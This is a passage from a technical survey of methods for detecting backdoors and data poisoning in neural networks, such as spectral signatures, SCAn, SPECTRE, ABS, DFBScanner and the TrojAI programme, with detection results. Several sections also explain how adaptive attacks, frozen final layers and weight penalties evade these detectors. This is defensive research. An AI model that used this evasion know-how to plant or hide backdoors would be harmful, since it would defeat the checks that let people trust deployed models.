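Reclassification leaves a wide gap between the two groups but requires training another network. The silhouette scores overlap. The class of warning signs, for example, scored 0.09 with and without poison. Cluster size separates the groups by only one percentage point, and a defender would have to know where to set the limit. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a detector for medical images that treats the smaller cluster as suspicious if it contains at most 35% of the class. That limit would flag two of the ten clean classes here, although the newer detector reduces the activations in another way and might split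 them differently.

Once a defender has found the poisoned examples, they can correct the labels and continue training instead of starting again. On an MNIST model with 33% poisoned data, this took 14 passes over the corrected examples, while training a new network took 80 passes over the full dataset. The error rate on a mix of clean and triggered images fell from 31–35% per class to at most 1.6%.

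### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for a single direction in which the poisoned examples differ, instead of two clusters. For each class, their method:

1. subtracts the class's average activation vector from every example's vector;
2. finds the direction v along which the centred vectors vary most (the top singular vector);
3. projects each centred vector onto v and squares the result to get the example's outlier score;
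4. removes the examples with the highest scores.

The defender removes 1.5 times as many training examples as the largest number they think could be poisoned, then trains a new network on the rest.

The method works if the poison causes most of the variation. Suppose a share ε of a class is poisoned and the average activations of clean and poisoned examples differ by a vector Δ. The covariance matrix of the whole class, which describes how much the activations vary in every direction, is then

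Σ = (1 − ε) Σ(clean) + ε Σ(poisoned) + ε(1 − ε) ΔΔᵀ.

The first two terms describe variation within each group. The last comes from the distance between the groups and adds variance only along Δ.

For example, suppose 10% of a class is poisoned, and the poisoned examples are shifted by 6 units along one direction. The shift adds a variance of 0.1 × 0.9 × 6² = 3.24. If the examples within each group have a variance of 0.5 along the same direction, the total is 3.74. Now suppose all the images also vary in brightness, which corresponds to an unrelated direction with a variance of 4. The top singular vector then points along the brightness direction instead of the direction of the shift. Because poisoned images are no brighter or darker than others, removing the 15% of examples with the highest scores removes only about 15% of the poison.

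In this example, v turns towards the poison once the shift exceeds about 6.2 units. With 5% poison, the same shift of 6 would add a variance of only 1.71, and the shift would have to exceed 8.6 units for v to turn. Sparse poison is therefore harder to detect, even if each poisoned example looks just as unusual.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if the squared distance between the two averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. Some threshold on the projection then has less than a fraction ε of the clean examples above it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples below it. With σ² = 4 and ε = 0.1, the guarantee requires a distance of about 15.5. The method can also succeed at smaller distances, as the example shows.

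In experiments on CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes. In the 16 main runs, the backdoors worked on 74.2% to 99.9% of triggered test images. The method left at most seven poisoned images in the training set when 500 had been added, and at most 57 when 250 had been added. After retraining, the share of triggered images classified as the target class was always within one percentage point of the share for a network trained on clean data.

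The run with 57 remaining images also had the weakest backdoor, at 74.2%. This is expected if the detector relies on the same strong response to the trigger that makes the backdoor effective. A weak response leaves more poisoned images undetected, but those images also have less effect. In this run, the retrained network put 2.0% of triggered images in the target class, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. Single-pixel triggers seem to be among the harder ones to detect. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also gives a single-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 as a case in which poisoned and clean activations separate poorly.

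The activations confirm that the poison dominated the variation in at least some classes. Adding poisoned car images to the cat class raised the largest singular value, which measures the spread along v, from 1,017 to 1,884, but raised the second largest only from 892 to 1,031. The same method failed on raw pixels, where ordinary differences between pictures outweighed the trigger.

Activation clustering decides whether a class contains poison, but this method removes the highest-scoring examples from every class. It therefore needs an estimate of the amount of poison, and it discards clean data even when there is no poison. In a later test on unpoisoned CIFAR-10, it discarded 15% of the images, and accuracy after retraining was 90.9% instead of 92.0%.

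### Triggers tied to a source class

According to *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), finding poisoned examples is an ill-defined task without some assumption about the data or the attack. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume latent separability, meaning that the poisoned and clean examples of a class form separate groups in the network's internal representation.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, investigated why the groups separate in ordinary backdoors. They poisoned 0.5% of a traffic-sign dataset, using triggered images from only one class. The trigger still made the network classify more than half of the images from all classes as the target class. When they put the trigger on random pictures from none of the classes, the network classified at least 98.7% as the target. It had evidently learned to recognise the trigger almost regardless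 of the rest of the image, so triggered images resembled each other more than clean images of the target class.

This changes if the trigger works only on images from one source class. The network then has to combine the trigger with the features of that class, and the activations of poisoned images move closer to those of clean ones. Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 such models on GTSRB and 320 on CIFAR-10, and as many with ordinary backdoors. They then measured how many clean classes each detector flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the target classes:

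| Detector | GTSRB, all source classes | GTSRB, one source class | CIFAR-10, all source classes | CIFAR-10, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| SCAn | 0% | 0.15% | 0% | 0% |

SCAn (statistical contamination analyser) is the detector that Tang and colleagues developed in response. Activation clustering examines each class on its own, whereas SCAn uses all classes to estimate how much the examples of one class normally differ. It assumes that an activation vector r is the sum of two parts,

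r = μ + e,

where μ is the same for all examples of a class and e is random variation with the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, μ would correspond to the person and e to pose, expression and lighting.

SCAn first estimates the covariance matrix S of the variation e from a small set of clean examples. For each class it then fits two descriptions, both with covariance S. One is a single group with centre μ, and the other is two groups with centres μ(1) and μ(2). It compares them by

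J = Σ [ (r − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ) − (r − μ(j))ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − μ(j)) ],

where the sum runs over the examples in the class and μ(j) is the centre of the group to which SCAn assigns the example. A large J means that two groups fit much better than one. As in Neural Cleanse, the final step is an outlier test across classes based on the median absolute deviation.

The factor S⁻¹ measures distances relative to the normal variation in each direction, which solves the problem in the brightness example above. Rescaling reduces the normal variance of brightness from 4 to 1. In the direction of the shift, it raises the normal variance from 0.5 to 1 and the variance added by the shift from 3.24 to 3.24 / 0.5 = 6.48, so the poison now accounts for most of the variation.

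SCAn needs a small set of clean examples for this. With one target class, a clean set amounting to 0.3% of the data was enough, even when up to 17% of the images in that set were poisoned. SCAn also needs enough poisoned images to form a second group. A version that checks inputs at run time needed about 50 triggered images before it could reliably flag more. Infecting many classes again weakens the outlier test. With a clean set of 1%, SCAn began to miss targets when the attacker used eight or more triggers, each with its own target class. A clean set of 18% was enough to handle 21 infected classes out of 43.

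The assumption of equal variation is plausible for faces and traffic signs, as Tang and colleagues argue, but less plausible for a class such as "warning signs" in the LISA data, which combines many designs and may vary more than a class with one design.

### SPECTRE and the test of latent separability

In 2021, Hayase, Kong and colleagues introduced SPECTRE, which rescales activations in a similar way but doesn't need a clean set. It estimates the covariance of the clean examples from the poisoned class itself, using robust estimators, which a minority of bad data points can hardly distort. After rescaling, the poisoned examples stand out more clearly along the top directions.

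Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, compared SPECTRE with the three earlier methods on CIFAR-10. They used six known attacks and two they designed to reduce the separation by altering only the training data. Each attack used 150 poisoned images with the target label, equal to 3% of a class. The table gives the share of these images that each method removed, averaged over three runs.

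| Attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (*BadNets*) | 98.0% | 100% | 99.1% | 100% |
| Blended image | 53.8% | 0% | 0% | 96.4% |
| Separate trigger for each image (ISSBA) | 63.5% | 0% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Separate trigger for each image (Dynamic) | 87.8% | 30.6% | 62.9% | 99.8% |
| Poisoned images with correct labels | 94.4% | 33.3% | 66.7% | 100% |
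| Trigger tied to a source class | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Adaptive blended image | 13.3% | 0% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Adaptive patch | 10.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Activation clustering did much worse here than in the original experiments, which all used poisoning rates of at least 10% of a class. Averages close to one third or two thirds suggest that a method found nearly all the poison in some of the three runs and none in the others. This happens when the method separates the groups well but doesn't always flag the class as poisoned.

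The share of poison removed is also an imperfect measure of success. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poison in two attacks. After retraining, the attack success rate fell from 95.3% to 1.1% for ISSBA, but it hardly changed for the trigger tied to a source class (96.5% to 96.4%), because the remaining poisoned images were enough to install the backdoor again.

SPECTRE removed almost all the poisoned images in the six known attacks, and only about 0.2% of the clean ones. It worked against the source-specific trigger, which qualifies Tang and colleagues' conclusion that the activations of poisoned and clean images become almost indistinguishable. Qi and colleagues found that the two groups remained visibly separate when training included standard data augmentation, such as randomly shifting and flipping images.

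All four methods failed against the two adaptive attacks. After SPECTRE cleaned the data, the backdoors still worked on 69.0% and 94.8% of triggered images, compared with 76.5% and 97.5% without a defence. The silhouette scores of the true groups were 0.11 and 0.09, whereas the known attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47. Chen and colleagues had seen no obvious way to get around activation clustering by altering only the training data. Tang and colleagues had run an automated search for a trigger that SCAn would miss and stopped after a month without success. Qi and colleagues showed that such attacks exist, so the earlier failures to find one were weak evidence of security.

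The counterexample also has limits. The adaptive attacks became much easier to detect when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000, because the network then learned a stronger response to the trigger. The adaptive blended attack also worked less often than the ordinary one, which had a success rate of 89.0%. And when the researchers used the true labels to find the best boundary between clean and poisoned examples, some difference remained, so the attacks had made the signal too weak for these detectors but had not removed it completely.

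SPECTRE's results have also been uneven outside this comparison. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) tests it on distilled data, a small synthetic training set that replaces a much larger one. SPECTRE separated the examples poisoned by the DOORPING attack from the clean ones on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10. On STL10, another image dataset, its accuracy was never above 50%, even though the experimenters specified which class to examine.

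Poisoned images that carry correct labels can be even harder to detect. Spectral signatures found most of them in the comparison by Qi and colleagues, but against an attack in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the method found none for most pairs of source and target classes. The defence received the correct target class, which contained 100 poisoned images, and flagged the 15% of images with the highest scores. Flagging 15% at random would have caught about 15 of the poisoned images.

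The same happened with a new attack in *Checkerboard* (2026). Spectral signatures flagged 15% of the clean images on CIFAR-10 and 19% on a subset of ImageNet, but none of the poisoned images on either. These below-chance results imply that the poisoned images lay closer to the middle of the class, along the direction the method examined, than many clean images did. Lowering the threshold would therefore mostly add false alarms. Confusion training, which makes clean data hard to fit so that only poisoned examples should have a low loss, also failed against this attack. The trigger was so weak that the network couldn't learn it under these conditions, so the poisoned images had high losses like the clean ones.

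Activation clustering also fails on natural trojans, which are triggers that exist in ordinary models. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes a search for them. When the researchers mixed triggered images with clean ones, the silhouette scores were no higher than for clean images alone, and many of the clean sets had the highest scores. The activations may look normal because a natural trigger uses features the network already associates with the target class.

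More recent work applies both methods to models that process program code. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) uses spectral signatures against attacks that reached a 100% success rate with as little as 1% of the data poisoned. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) tests several variants of activation clustering and cautions that the method often depends on the distinct activations that explicit triggers produce, so it is less likely to detect poisoned code without them.

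The detector for medical images combines the two methods. It ranks the examples in each class by spectral score, scales the ranks to between 0 and 1, and averages each with a second number, which is 1 if the example belongs to a suspiciously small cluster and 0 otherwise. Ranking makes the scores comparable across classes, and requiring both signals can reduce false alarms. But both signals depend on latent separability, so poison that mixes with the clean examples weakens both.

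### Stimulating one neuron at a time

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation), by Liu and colleagues, needs one clean sample per class instead of the training data. It raises or lowers a neuron's activation directly and measures how the output changes. If a neuron responds to the trigger, setting its activation to the right level should make the network predict the target class even without the trigger.

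Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that classifies cars and aeroplanes. For a clean picture of an aeroplane, one neuron has an activation of 20. Raising it to about 70, while keeping the other neurons in its layer unchanged, increases the output for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2, which exceeds the output for "aeroplane". If the same neuron has this effect on pictures from every other class, it is a candidate for carrying the backdoor.

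To find such neurons, ABS needs the output for each class as a function of one neuron's activation x. In networks whose neurons return either zero or a linear function of their input, the graph of this output consists of straight segments. Computing all segments exactly is too slow, because their number can grow as fast as N^k for k layers of N neurons. ABS therefore evaluates the network at selected values of x and adds more values wherever neighbouring points don't lie on a line, which makes it less likely to miss a narrow peak.

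It then measures how far neuron n can raise the output Z for class c:

E(n, c) = min over images of [ highest Z over all x − Z at the original activation ].

The images come from all classes other than c. Taking the minimum excludes neurons that affect only some of these images. ABS ranks neurons by the difference between their highest and second-highest E, because a neuron that detects an ordinary feature, such as a shape common to two kinds of object, often raises both classes, whereas a backdoor neuron mainly raises the target.

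Some clean neurons still pass this test because they represent a strong feature of one class. ABS therefore checks each candidate by searching for an input pattern that drives the neuron to the critical level. The attacker's trigger is one such pattern for a backdoor neuron. An ordinary neuron usually depends on the same features as many other neurons, so its activation is difficult to change on its own. ABS reports a backdoor if the pattern it finds makes the network classify all the clean images as the same class.

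Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, with six datasets and seven network designs. With one image per class, it detected more than 90% of the backdoors in most settings and all of them in many. The triggers included patches and Instagram-style photo filters. By comparison, Neural Cleanse detected about 67% of models backdoored with patches covering 6% of a CIFAR-10 image when it had all 50,000 training images, and 20% when it had one image per class.

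The advantage comes partly from the neuron giving the search a starting point. In one backdoored model, Neural Cleanse recovered a pattern close to the trigger in 60% of runs, but in the other 40% it found what looked like an aeroplane's wing, a real feature of the target class. ABS also found suspicious behaviour in at least one of 30 models downloaded from the internet. Nobody knew whether these models were clean, so the finding could be a planted backdoor, a natural one or a false alarm.

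ABS depends on a single neuron being enough to raise the target class's score. If the backdoor needs several neurons to act together, changing each one separately may have little effect. Testing groups is possible in principle, but a layer of 4,096 neurons has about 8.4 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. According to a 2025 survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, attackers can spread a trigger's influence over many neurons.

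Liu and colleagues also assume that each target class has one trigger and that the trigger works on every source class. Tang and colleagues tested the second assumption on 320 clean CIFAR-10 models and 320 with source-specific triggers. ABS flagged 64.3% of the clean models at the threshold that caught 95% of the backdoored ones, and 97.1% at the threshold that caught 99%. Their explanation is that several neurons may respond to a source-specific trigger, and that part of this response comes from the features of the source class, so the trigger alone changes it less. On ordinary backdoors, ABS performed about as well as SCAn.

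The Purdue University dissertation *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks* presents another method for more complex triggers. The method compares the features of a suspected trigger with those that naturally distinguish the classes, to determine whether the search has found an injected pattern or an ordinary feature such as the aeroplane's wing.

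## Final-layer weights: finding the target class in a single model

ABS still needs an image from each class. A defender with no images can look at the weights of the final layer, where each class has its own row. If a backdoor makes one class easy to reach from all the others, that class's row may stand out. The simplest version compares the rows within a single model, so it needs no reference models either.

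Neither of the two papers that Noppel and Wressnegger cite for anomalies in weight distributions seems to examine such distributions. Gao and colleagues refer in their title to the cost of classifying samples, which depends on the samples as well as the weights, so the defender has to run the model. *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) tests weight distributions more directly.

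### Why a backdoor raises the target's weights

The final layer receives a vector z of activations, usually called features. Class i has a weight vector w(i) and a bias b(i), and its score is w(i) · z + b(i). The network predicts the class with the highest score.

A trigger changes the features by some amount δ. To move a triggered image from its true class j to the target class t, the network must satisfy

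(w(t) − w(j)) · z + (w(t) − w(j)) · δ + b(t) − b(j) > 0.

The first term compares the two classes on the original features. If the network classifies the image correctly with high confidence, this term is strongly negative. If it is −8, for example, the trigger and the difference in biases must together add more than 8, and the same trigger has to work for images from every class.

Fields and colleagues explain how training brings this about. For each example, the usual algorithm changes the weights of class i by

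w(i) ← w(i) + η · ( y(i) − p(i) ) · z,

where η is the learning rate, y(i) is 1 if the example has label i and 0 otherwise, and p(i) is the predicted probability of class i. The bracket is positive only for examples labelled i. An ordinary class therefore adds the features of its own examples to its weights and subtracts some of the features of all other examples.

Training also adds the features of the poisoned examples to the target class's weights. A stop sign with a small trigger still has most of the features of a stop sign, so the target class's weights gain features from every class in the dataset. In many networks these features come from a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so adding them can only raise the weights. The target class's average weight should therefore be higher than those of the other classes.

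This argument depends on non-negative features and on a trigger that works for all classes, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* also points out. If the trigger works only on stop signs, the target class gains only the features of stop signs, which should produce a weaker anomaly in its weights.

### Testing for one high average

Fields and colleagues average the weights in each row and apply Dixon's Q test, which looks for a single outlier in a small sample:

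Q = (highest average − second highest) / (highest average − lowest).

Suppose a model with five classes has average weights of −0.015, −0.012, −0.010, −0.008 and 0.021. Then

Q = (0.021 + 0.008) / (0.021 + 0.015) = 0.81.

Standard tables give a critical value of 0.642 for five values at 90% confidence, so the test flags the last class. If that class's average were −0.004, Q would be 0.004 / 0.011 = 0.36 and the model would pass. The model would also pass if the attacker infected a second class and raised its average from −0.015 to 0.019. Q would fall to 0.002 / 0.033 = 0.06, because the only gap the test measures is the one between the top two classes. An analyst who looked at the five averages would still notice that two are far above the rest.

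Fields and colleagues tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean image classifiers from TrojAI. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the models with polygon-shaped patches as triggers and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. For models with photo filters as triggers, the paper reports a miss rate of 2% in its text but 16.3% in a table, both at a false positive rate of 9%. If the table is right, filters are much harder to detect than patches, and the test would have to flag 44.6% of clean models to miss only 4.7% of the models with filters.

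On traffic signs (GTSRB), Q separated all 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones. The test also identified the target class in two face-recognition and two speech-recognition networks infected with Trojan Attack. It missed the target in an age classifier infected in the same way. The attack had raised the target's average and lowered those of the other classes, but the target's average was unusually low in the clean version, so the increase didn't make it stand out.

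The method did much worse in a larger test by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. It detected 64.1% of 1,200 backdoored models and flagged 11.4% of 210 clean ones, even with the best threshold chosen for each combination of dataset and network design. Results depended heavily on the design. Among CIFAR-10 models with patches of various shapes and positions, the method detected 31 of 32 backdoors in ResNet18 but none of 32 in PreactResNet18, a variant that applies the ReLU at a different point. It also failed on vision transformers. A standard vision transformer has no ReLU before its final layer, and a network like PreactResNet18 may not have one there either. Without that ReLU, features can be negative, so adding them need not raise the average weight.

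### Adding indicators beyond the average

Yu and colleagues examined the final layers of several backdoored networks and found that some had not clearly raised the target's weights. The inequality above allows for this, since a network can instead raise the bias b(t), as one ResNet18 model with a blended trigger did, or change only the weights that respond to δ. In that ResNet18 model, the target's weights had a median similar to those of the other classes but the highest upper quartile.

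Their detector, DFBScanner, therefore computes 13 main indicators for each class. The most important are:

- the average and the variance of the weights;
- the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and measures how strongly a class responds to features in either direction;
- the weight energy, which is the average squared weight expressed relative to the other classes;
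- the bias, both alone and added to the sum of the weights;
- the average cosine distance from the class's weight vector to those of the other classes, which is large if the vector points in an unusual direction.

Derived versions, such as the number of standard deviations from the average class, bring the total to 62. The L2 norm and the weight energy were the best single indicators for most network designs. They also reveal attacks that flip individual bits of a model in memory, which often don't show up in the average weight.

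DFBScanner scales the selected indicators to between 0 and 1 and averages them, which gives one score s(i) per class. It then compares these scores with the average scores c(i) of clean models by their cosine similarity,

Σ s(i) c(i) / ( √Σ s(i)² · √Σ c(i)² ).

If the similarity is below a threshold, DFBScanner reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target. Because the comparison is with clean models rather than between classes, infecting every class doesn't hide the attack. It flagged all 120 models in which each class had a trigger leading to another class.

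The table shows true and false positive rates. The small benchmark is the one described above, and the full one contains 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models. TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset | Average weight, small benchmark | DFBScanner, small benchmark | DFBScanner, full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.0% / 45.5% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.7% / 7.6% | 88.3% / 1.5% | 90.2% / 7.1% |
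| GTSRB | 75.7% / 9.0% | 99.0% / 0% | 98.4% / 0.7% |
| TinyImageNet | 42.5% / 4.5% | 97.9% / 2.3% | 98.2% / 7.1% |
| All | 64.1% / 11.4% | 97.2% / 1.0% | 97.2% / 4.2% |

The abstract gives the false positive rate from the small benchmark (two clean models out of 210). The full benchmark's rate of 4.2% (16 out of 382) is the better estimate.

With a small set of indicators chosen for each dataset and network design, the scan takes about one millisecond per model on an ordinary processor, excluding the time to load the model. Using all 62 indicators takes 0.73 seconds on average and gives a true positive rate of 95.9% and a false positive rate of 4.2% on the small benchmark. Neural Cleanse took more than six minutes per CIFAR-10 model on a graphics processor.

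Yu and colleagues' method needs no images to test a model, so they call it data-free. They chose its indicators and thresholds using 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, which they trained on the same datasets and with the same network designs as the test models. Someone who downloads one unusual model would first have to train a comparable collection, which requires data. The collection doesn't have to include every attack, since a detector set up with a random half of them still detected 88–100% of backdoors on each dataset.

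Yu and colleagues also tried a setting without labelled models, where a defender downloads a batch of similar models and looks for those that differ from the rest. With three backdoored models for each combination of dataset and design, this method found 51 of the 54 backdoored models and raised no false alarms among 382 clean ones. The defender needs several models with the same classes and design, most of them clean. Yu and colleagues say only that the threshold and the clean average were unavailable in this setting, so they may still have used labelled models to choose the indicators.

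Qi and colleagues designed an adaptive patch attack that all four of their activation-based detectors missed. Yu and colleagues infected 44 models with such patches. DFBScanner detected all 44, and the average-weight test detected 43. Poisoned examples can therefore cause detectable changes in the final-layer weights even when their activations mix with those of clean examples.

### Early layers of vision transformers

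In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026) look for a mark much earlier in the network. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each as a vector. Another vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and the final layer uses this token to classify the image. Every layer adds its results to these vectors through matrices called output projections.

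Because all layers write to the same space, a defender can compare an early output projection W with the final layer's weight vector c(i) for class i. Each entry of c(i)ᵀW measures how directly one unit in the early layer raises or lowers the score for that class. Early layers normally contribute to general features, so a strong direct link to one class may be a shortcut that the backdoor created. The score for class i is

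s(i) = number of entries of |c(i)ᵀW| above a threshold t,

summed over the first few layers. (The formula in the paper counts the entries, whereas the accompanying text describes adding their values.) The outlier test is

Z = ( s(top) − s(second) ) / max( standard deviation of all scores except the top one, t ),

and it flags the model if Z exceeds 3. Taking the maximum with t avoids division by zero when only one class has any entries above the threshold.

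Another experiment in the same paper supports the idea that these matrices carry the backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between images with and without the known trigger, then scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction r that represents the trigger. They replaced each matrix W that writes to the shared space with W − r rᵀ W, so that it could no longer write along r. In 33 models, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%.

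The detector doesn't need the trigger or any images, and it takes about a minute per model. It easily detects WaNet, which warps the image slightly, and BPP, which reduces the number of colours. SSBA, which gives every image its own faint pattern, is often a borderline case. It fails completely on patch triggers such as those of Trojan Attack. Karayalçin and colleagues suggest that when a faint change is spread over the image, the network can recognise it in each image patch separately, so the information reaches the class token in earlier layers. They suggest that recognising a fixed patch trigger depends more on its position.

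These results come from a search over many thresholds and numbers of layers. WaNet gave a high Z for the correct class in many combinations, and SSBA did so in fewer. A defender would have to choose one combination in advance, and the detector's description includes no false positive rate for clean models. Final-layer indicators may be the better choice for patches, since DFBScanner detected 96.8% of backdoors in the vision transformers of the full benchmark, which included patch attacks. However, DFBScanner had labelled models for comparison.

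### Innocent causes of unusual weights

A high row average doesn't prove manipulation, because the same update rule can raise a row in an honest model. At the start of training, a network with K classes gives each a probability of about 1/K. For N training examples, of which n(i) belong to class i, the sum of y(i) − p(i) is then

n(i) − N/K.

If the features of all examples are about equally large, training initially raises the weights of classes with more images than average and lowers those of classes with fewer, roughly in proportion to the difference. GTSRB has 39,209 training images in 43 classes, or 912 per class on average. A class with 2,250 images is about 1,340 above that average, and one with 210 is about 700 below it. If an attacker gave the target label to a tenth of the dataset, an average-sized target class would end up about 3,800 above the average, so poisoning resembles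 an extreme class imbalance. The effect weakens as the network learns to predict common classes more often.

Fields and colleagues conclude that the signature doesn't depend on how the training data are distributed. They infected the GTSRB class that has 210 images in one model and the class that has 2,250 in another, and the target stood out in both. The two clean models in this comparison had no notable outlier. These results are reassuring but limited, and in the test by Yu and colleagues, the average-weight method flagged 9.0% of the clean GTSRB models. A medical dataset in which "healthy" outnumbers all other classes would be a harder case, because only one row would get the extra increase.

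DFBScanner reduces this problem by comparing each class with the same class in clean models. If a common class always has a high score, the average for clean models is also high. On the full benchmark, the detector flagged one of 150 clean GTSRB models. The comparison corrects for imbalance only if the clean models were trained on data with a similar imbalance.

Fine-tuning can have the same effect as imbalance. If a company keeps training a model mainly on images from one class, perhaps because the model made too many errors on that class, the update rule raises that class's weights. Yu and colleagues describe their clean models as trained from scratch, so their false positive rate may not apply to fine-tuned models.

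Regularisation matters less for Q than for some other indicators. Weight decay, a common form, shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Q is a ratio, so multiplying all weights by the same number doesn't change it, whereas norms and variances change unless the detector rescales them. But weight decay may still affect classes unequally, since rare classes receive fewer updates to counteract it. Other training settings can matter too. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, both false alarms came from clean models with a lower learning rate. Yu and colleagues used the same optimiser and learning rate for all four datasets, so their benchmark provides little evidence about the effect of changing these settings.

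Two networks can compute the same scores and still differ in which class has the highest average weight. Suppose class A has weights of 3 and −1 on two features, and class B has weights of 1 and 4. The averages are 1 and 2.5. If the weights and bias that produce the first feature are divided by 10, that feature becomes ten times smaller after the ReLU, and multiplying its final-layer weights by 10 keeps every score the same. But the averages are now 14.5 for A and 7 for B. Training can produce such differences in scale by chance, and an attacker could introduce them on purpose without losing accuracy, though the rescaled weights might look unusual in other ways.

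### Backdoors outside the final layer

A backdoor can also leave little trace in the final layer because earlier layers implement most of it. In Fields and colleagues' speech-recognition networks, the target class's average final-layer weight rose almost twice as much when Trojan Attack worked through a late layer as when it worked through an earlier one.

Yu and colleagues explain DFBScanner's weakest results similarly. Two of their network designs end in several fully connected layers, and the anomaly can spread across them. On CIFAR-10, the detector found 66% and 80% of the backdoors in these designs, compared with 96–100% in the other four. The difference was much smaller on GTSRB, which has more classes.

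An attacker can keep the backdoor out of the final layer. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its final layer and retrained the earlier layers on poisoned data. DFBScanner flagged only 11.7% of these models on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on GTSRB. These were false alarms, because the frozen weights came from a clean model, although Yu and colleagues take them to mean that DFBScanner still catches some of the backdoors. Freezing lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and accuracy on clean images by 2 to 3.

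A less drastic method is to penalise differences between the target class's weights and those of the other classes during training. When Fields and colleagues did this on GTSRB, the target's average weight no longer stood out. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. Many of the target's weights had almost the same small negative value. This pattern was easy to see in a plot, but Q doesn't measure it. DFBScanner still detected 65.0% of models trained with a similar penalty on CIFAR-10 and 56.7% on GTSRB.

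The signature can be missing even when training changes only the final layer. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) describes classifiers that look for defects in program code, trained with all the pretrained weights frozen. Their backdoors worked more than 60% of the time, but the weights of the target class showed no major shift.

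## The TrojAI programme: learning from collections of clean and backdoored models

DFBScanner's indicators and thresholds were chosen using models known to be clean or backdoored. TrojAI produced collections of such models for many types of network. Some research teams used these collections to train a classifier, with each model as one example labelled "clean" or "backdoored", so they didn't have to decide in advance which weights or outputs to look for.

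### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started it in 2020. In 2022 it extended the programme to cover more types of model and the removal of backdoors. The final report, by Reese and colleagues, came out in January 2026.

TrojAI ran in rounds. For each round, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained clean and backdoored models and gave some of them to the teams with labels. Each team used these to build a detector and submitted it as a self-contained software package. NIST then ran the detector on a test set that the teams never saw. It also ran the best detectors on a separate holdout set, because a team that submits many versions can learn something about the test set from its scores.

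The first of the 24 detection rounds, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, question answering, object detection, malware detection, reinforcement learning (in which a model learns to act through rewards) and, in April 2024, large language models.

At first, the main measure was cross-entropy. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss for that model is −ln p, and its score is the average loss over all models. Answering 50% every time gives a score of 0.69, and the target in early rounds was half of that, 0.345. Confident errors raise the score sharply. A detector that gives the correct answer a probability of 99% for 95 models and 0.1% for the other five scores 0.355, so it misses the target despite being right 95% of the time. Moving all answers towards 50% could also improve a detector's score. The programme therefore switched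 its main measure to ROC AUC, which depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

### Classifying a model by its answers

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), an early method of learning from other models, uses a model's outputs instead of its weights. It comes from *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019). The procedure, which *BELT* (2023), a paper on a backdoor attack, describes in an appendix, is:

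1. Train many "shadow models" on a small dataset, some of them clean and some backdoored by various attacks. Stop the training early to save time.
2. Give every shadow model the same queries and join its outputs into one long vector.
3. Train a meta-classifier to predict from this vector whether the shadow model has a backdoor, and adjust the queries along the way.
4. Give the final queries to the suspect model and let the meta-classifier score its outputs.

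Write f(i) for shadow model i, b(i) for its label, q(1) to q(k) for the queries and g for the meta-classifier. Step 3 then minimises

Σ ℓ( b(i), g( f(i)(q(1)), …, f(i)(q(k)) ) )

over both the queries and the weights of g, where ℓ is a loss that is small when the prediction is right. The shadow models themselves stay fixed. The queries don't have to resemble real inputs. A query is useful if clean and backdoored models tend to answer it differently.

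Because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect, the researchers use a procedure they call jumbo learning to generate shadow models that represent many attacks. They found that MNTD outperformed earlier detectors in most cases and also detected types of attack not included in its training. But each meta-classifier works for only one dataset, because a model with other classes needs different queries and returns different outputs. The defender therefore has to train new shadow models for each new task.

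### Weight statistics

In TrojAI, a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) computed statistics of each model's weights, for each layer or for each channel within a layer, and trained a classifier on them. The statistics included the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and skewness of the weights, several norms, and the singular values of the weight matrices. The classifier was a random forest or a gradient boosting machine, both of which combine many decision trees.

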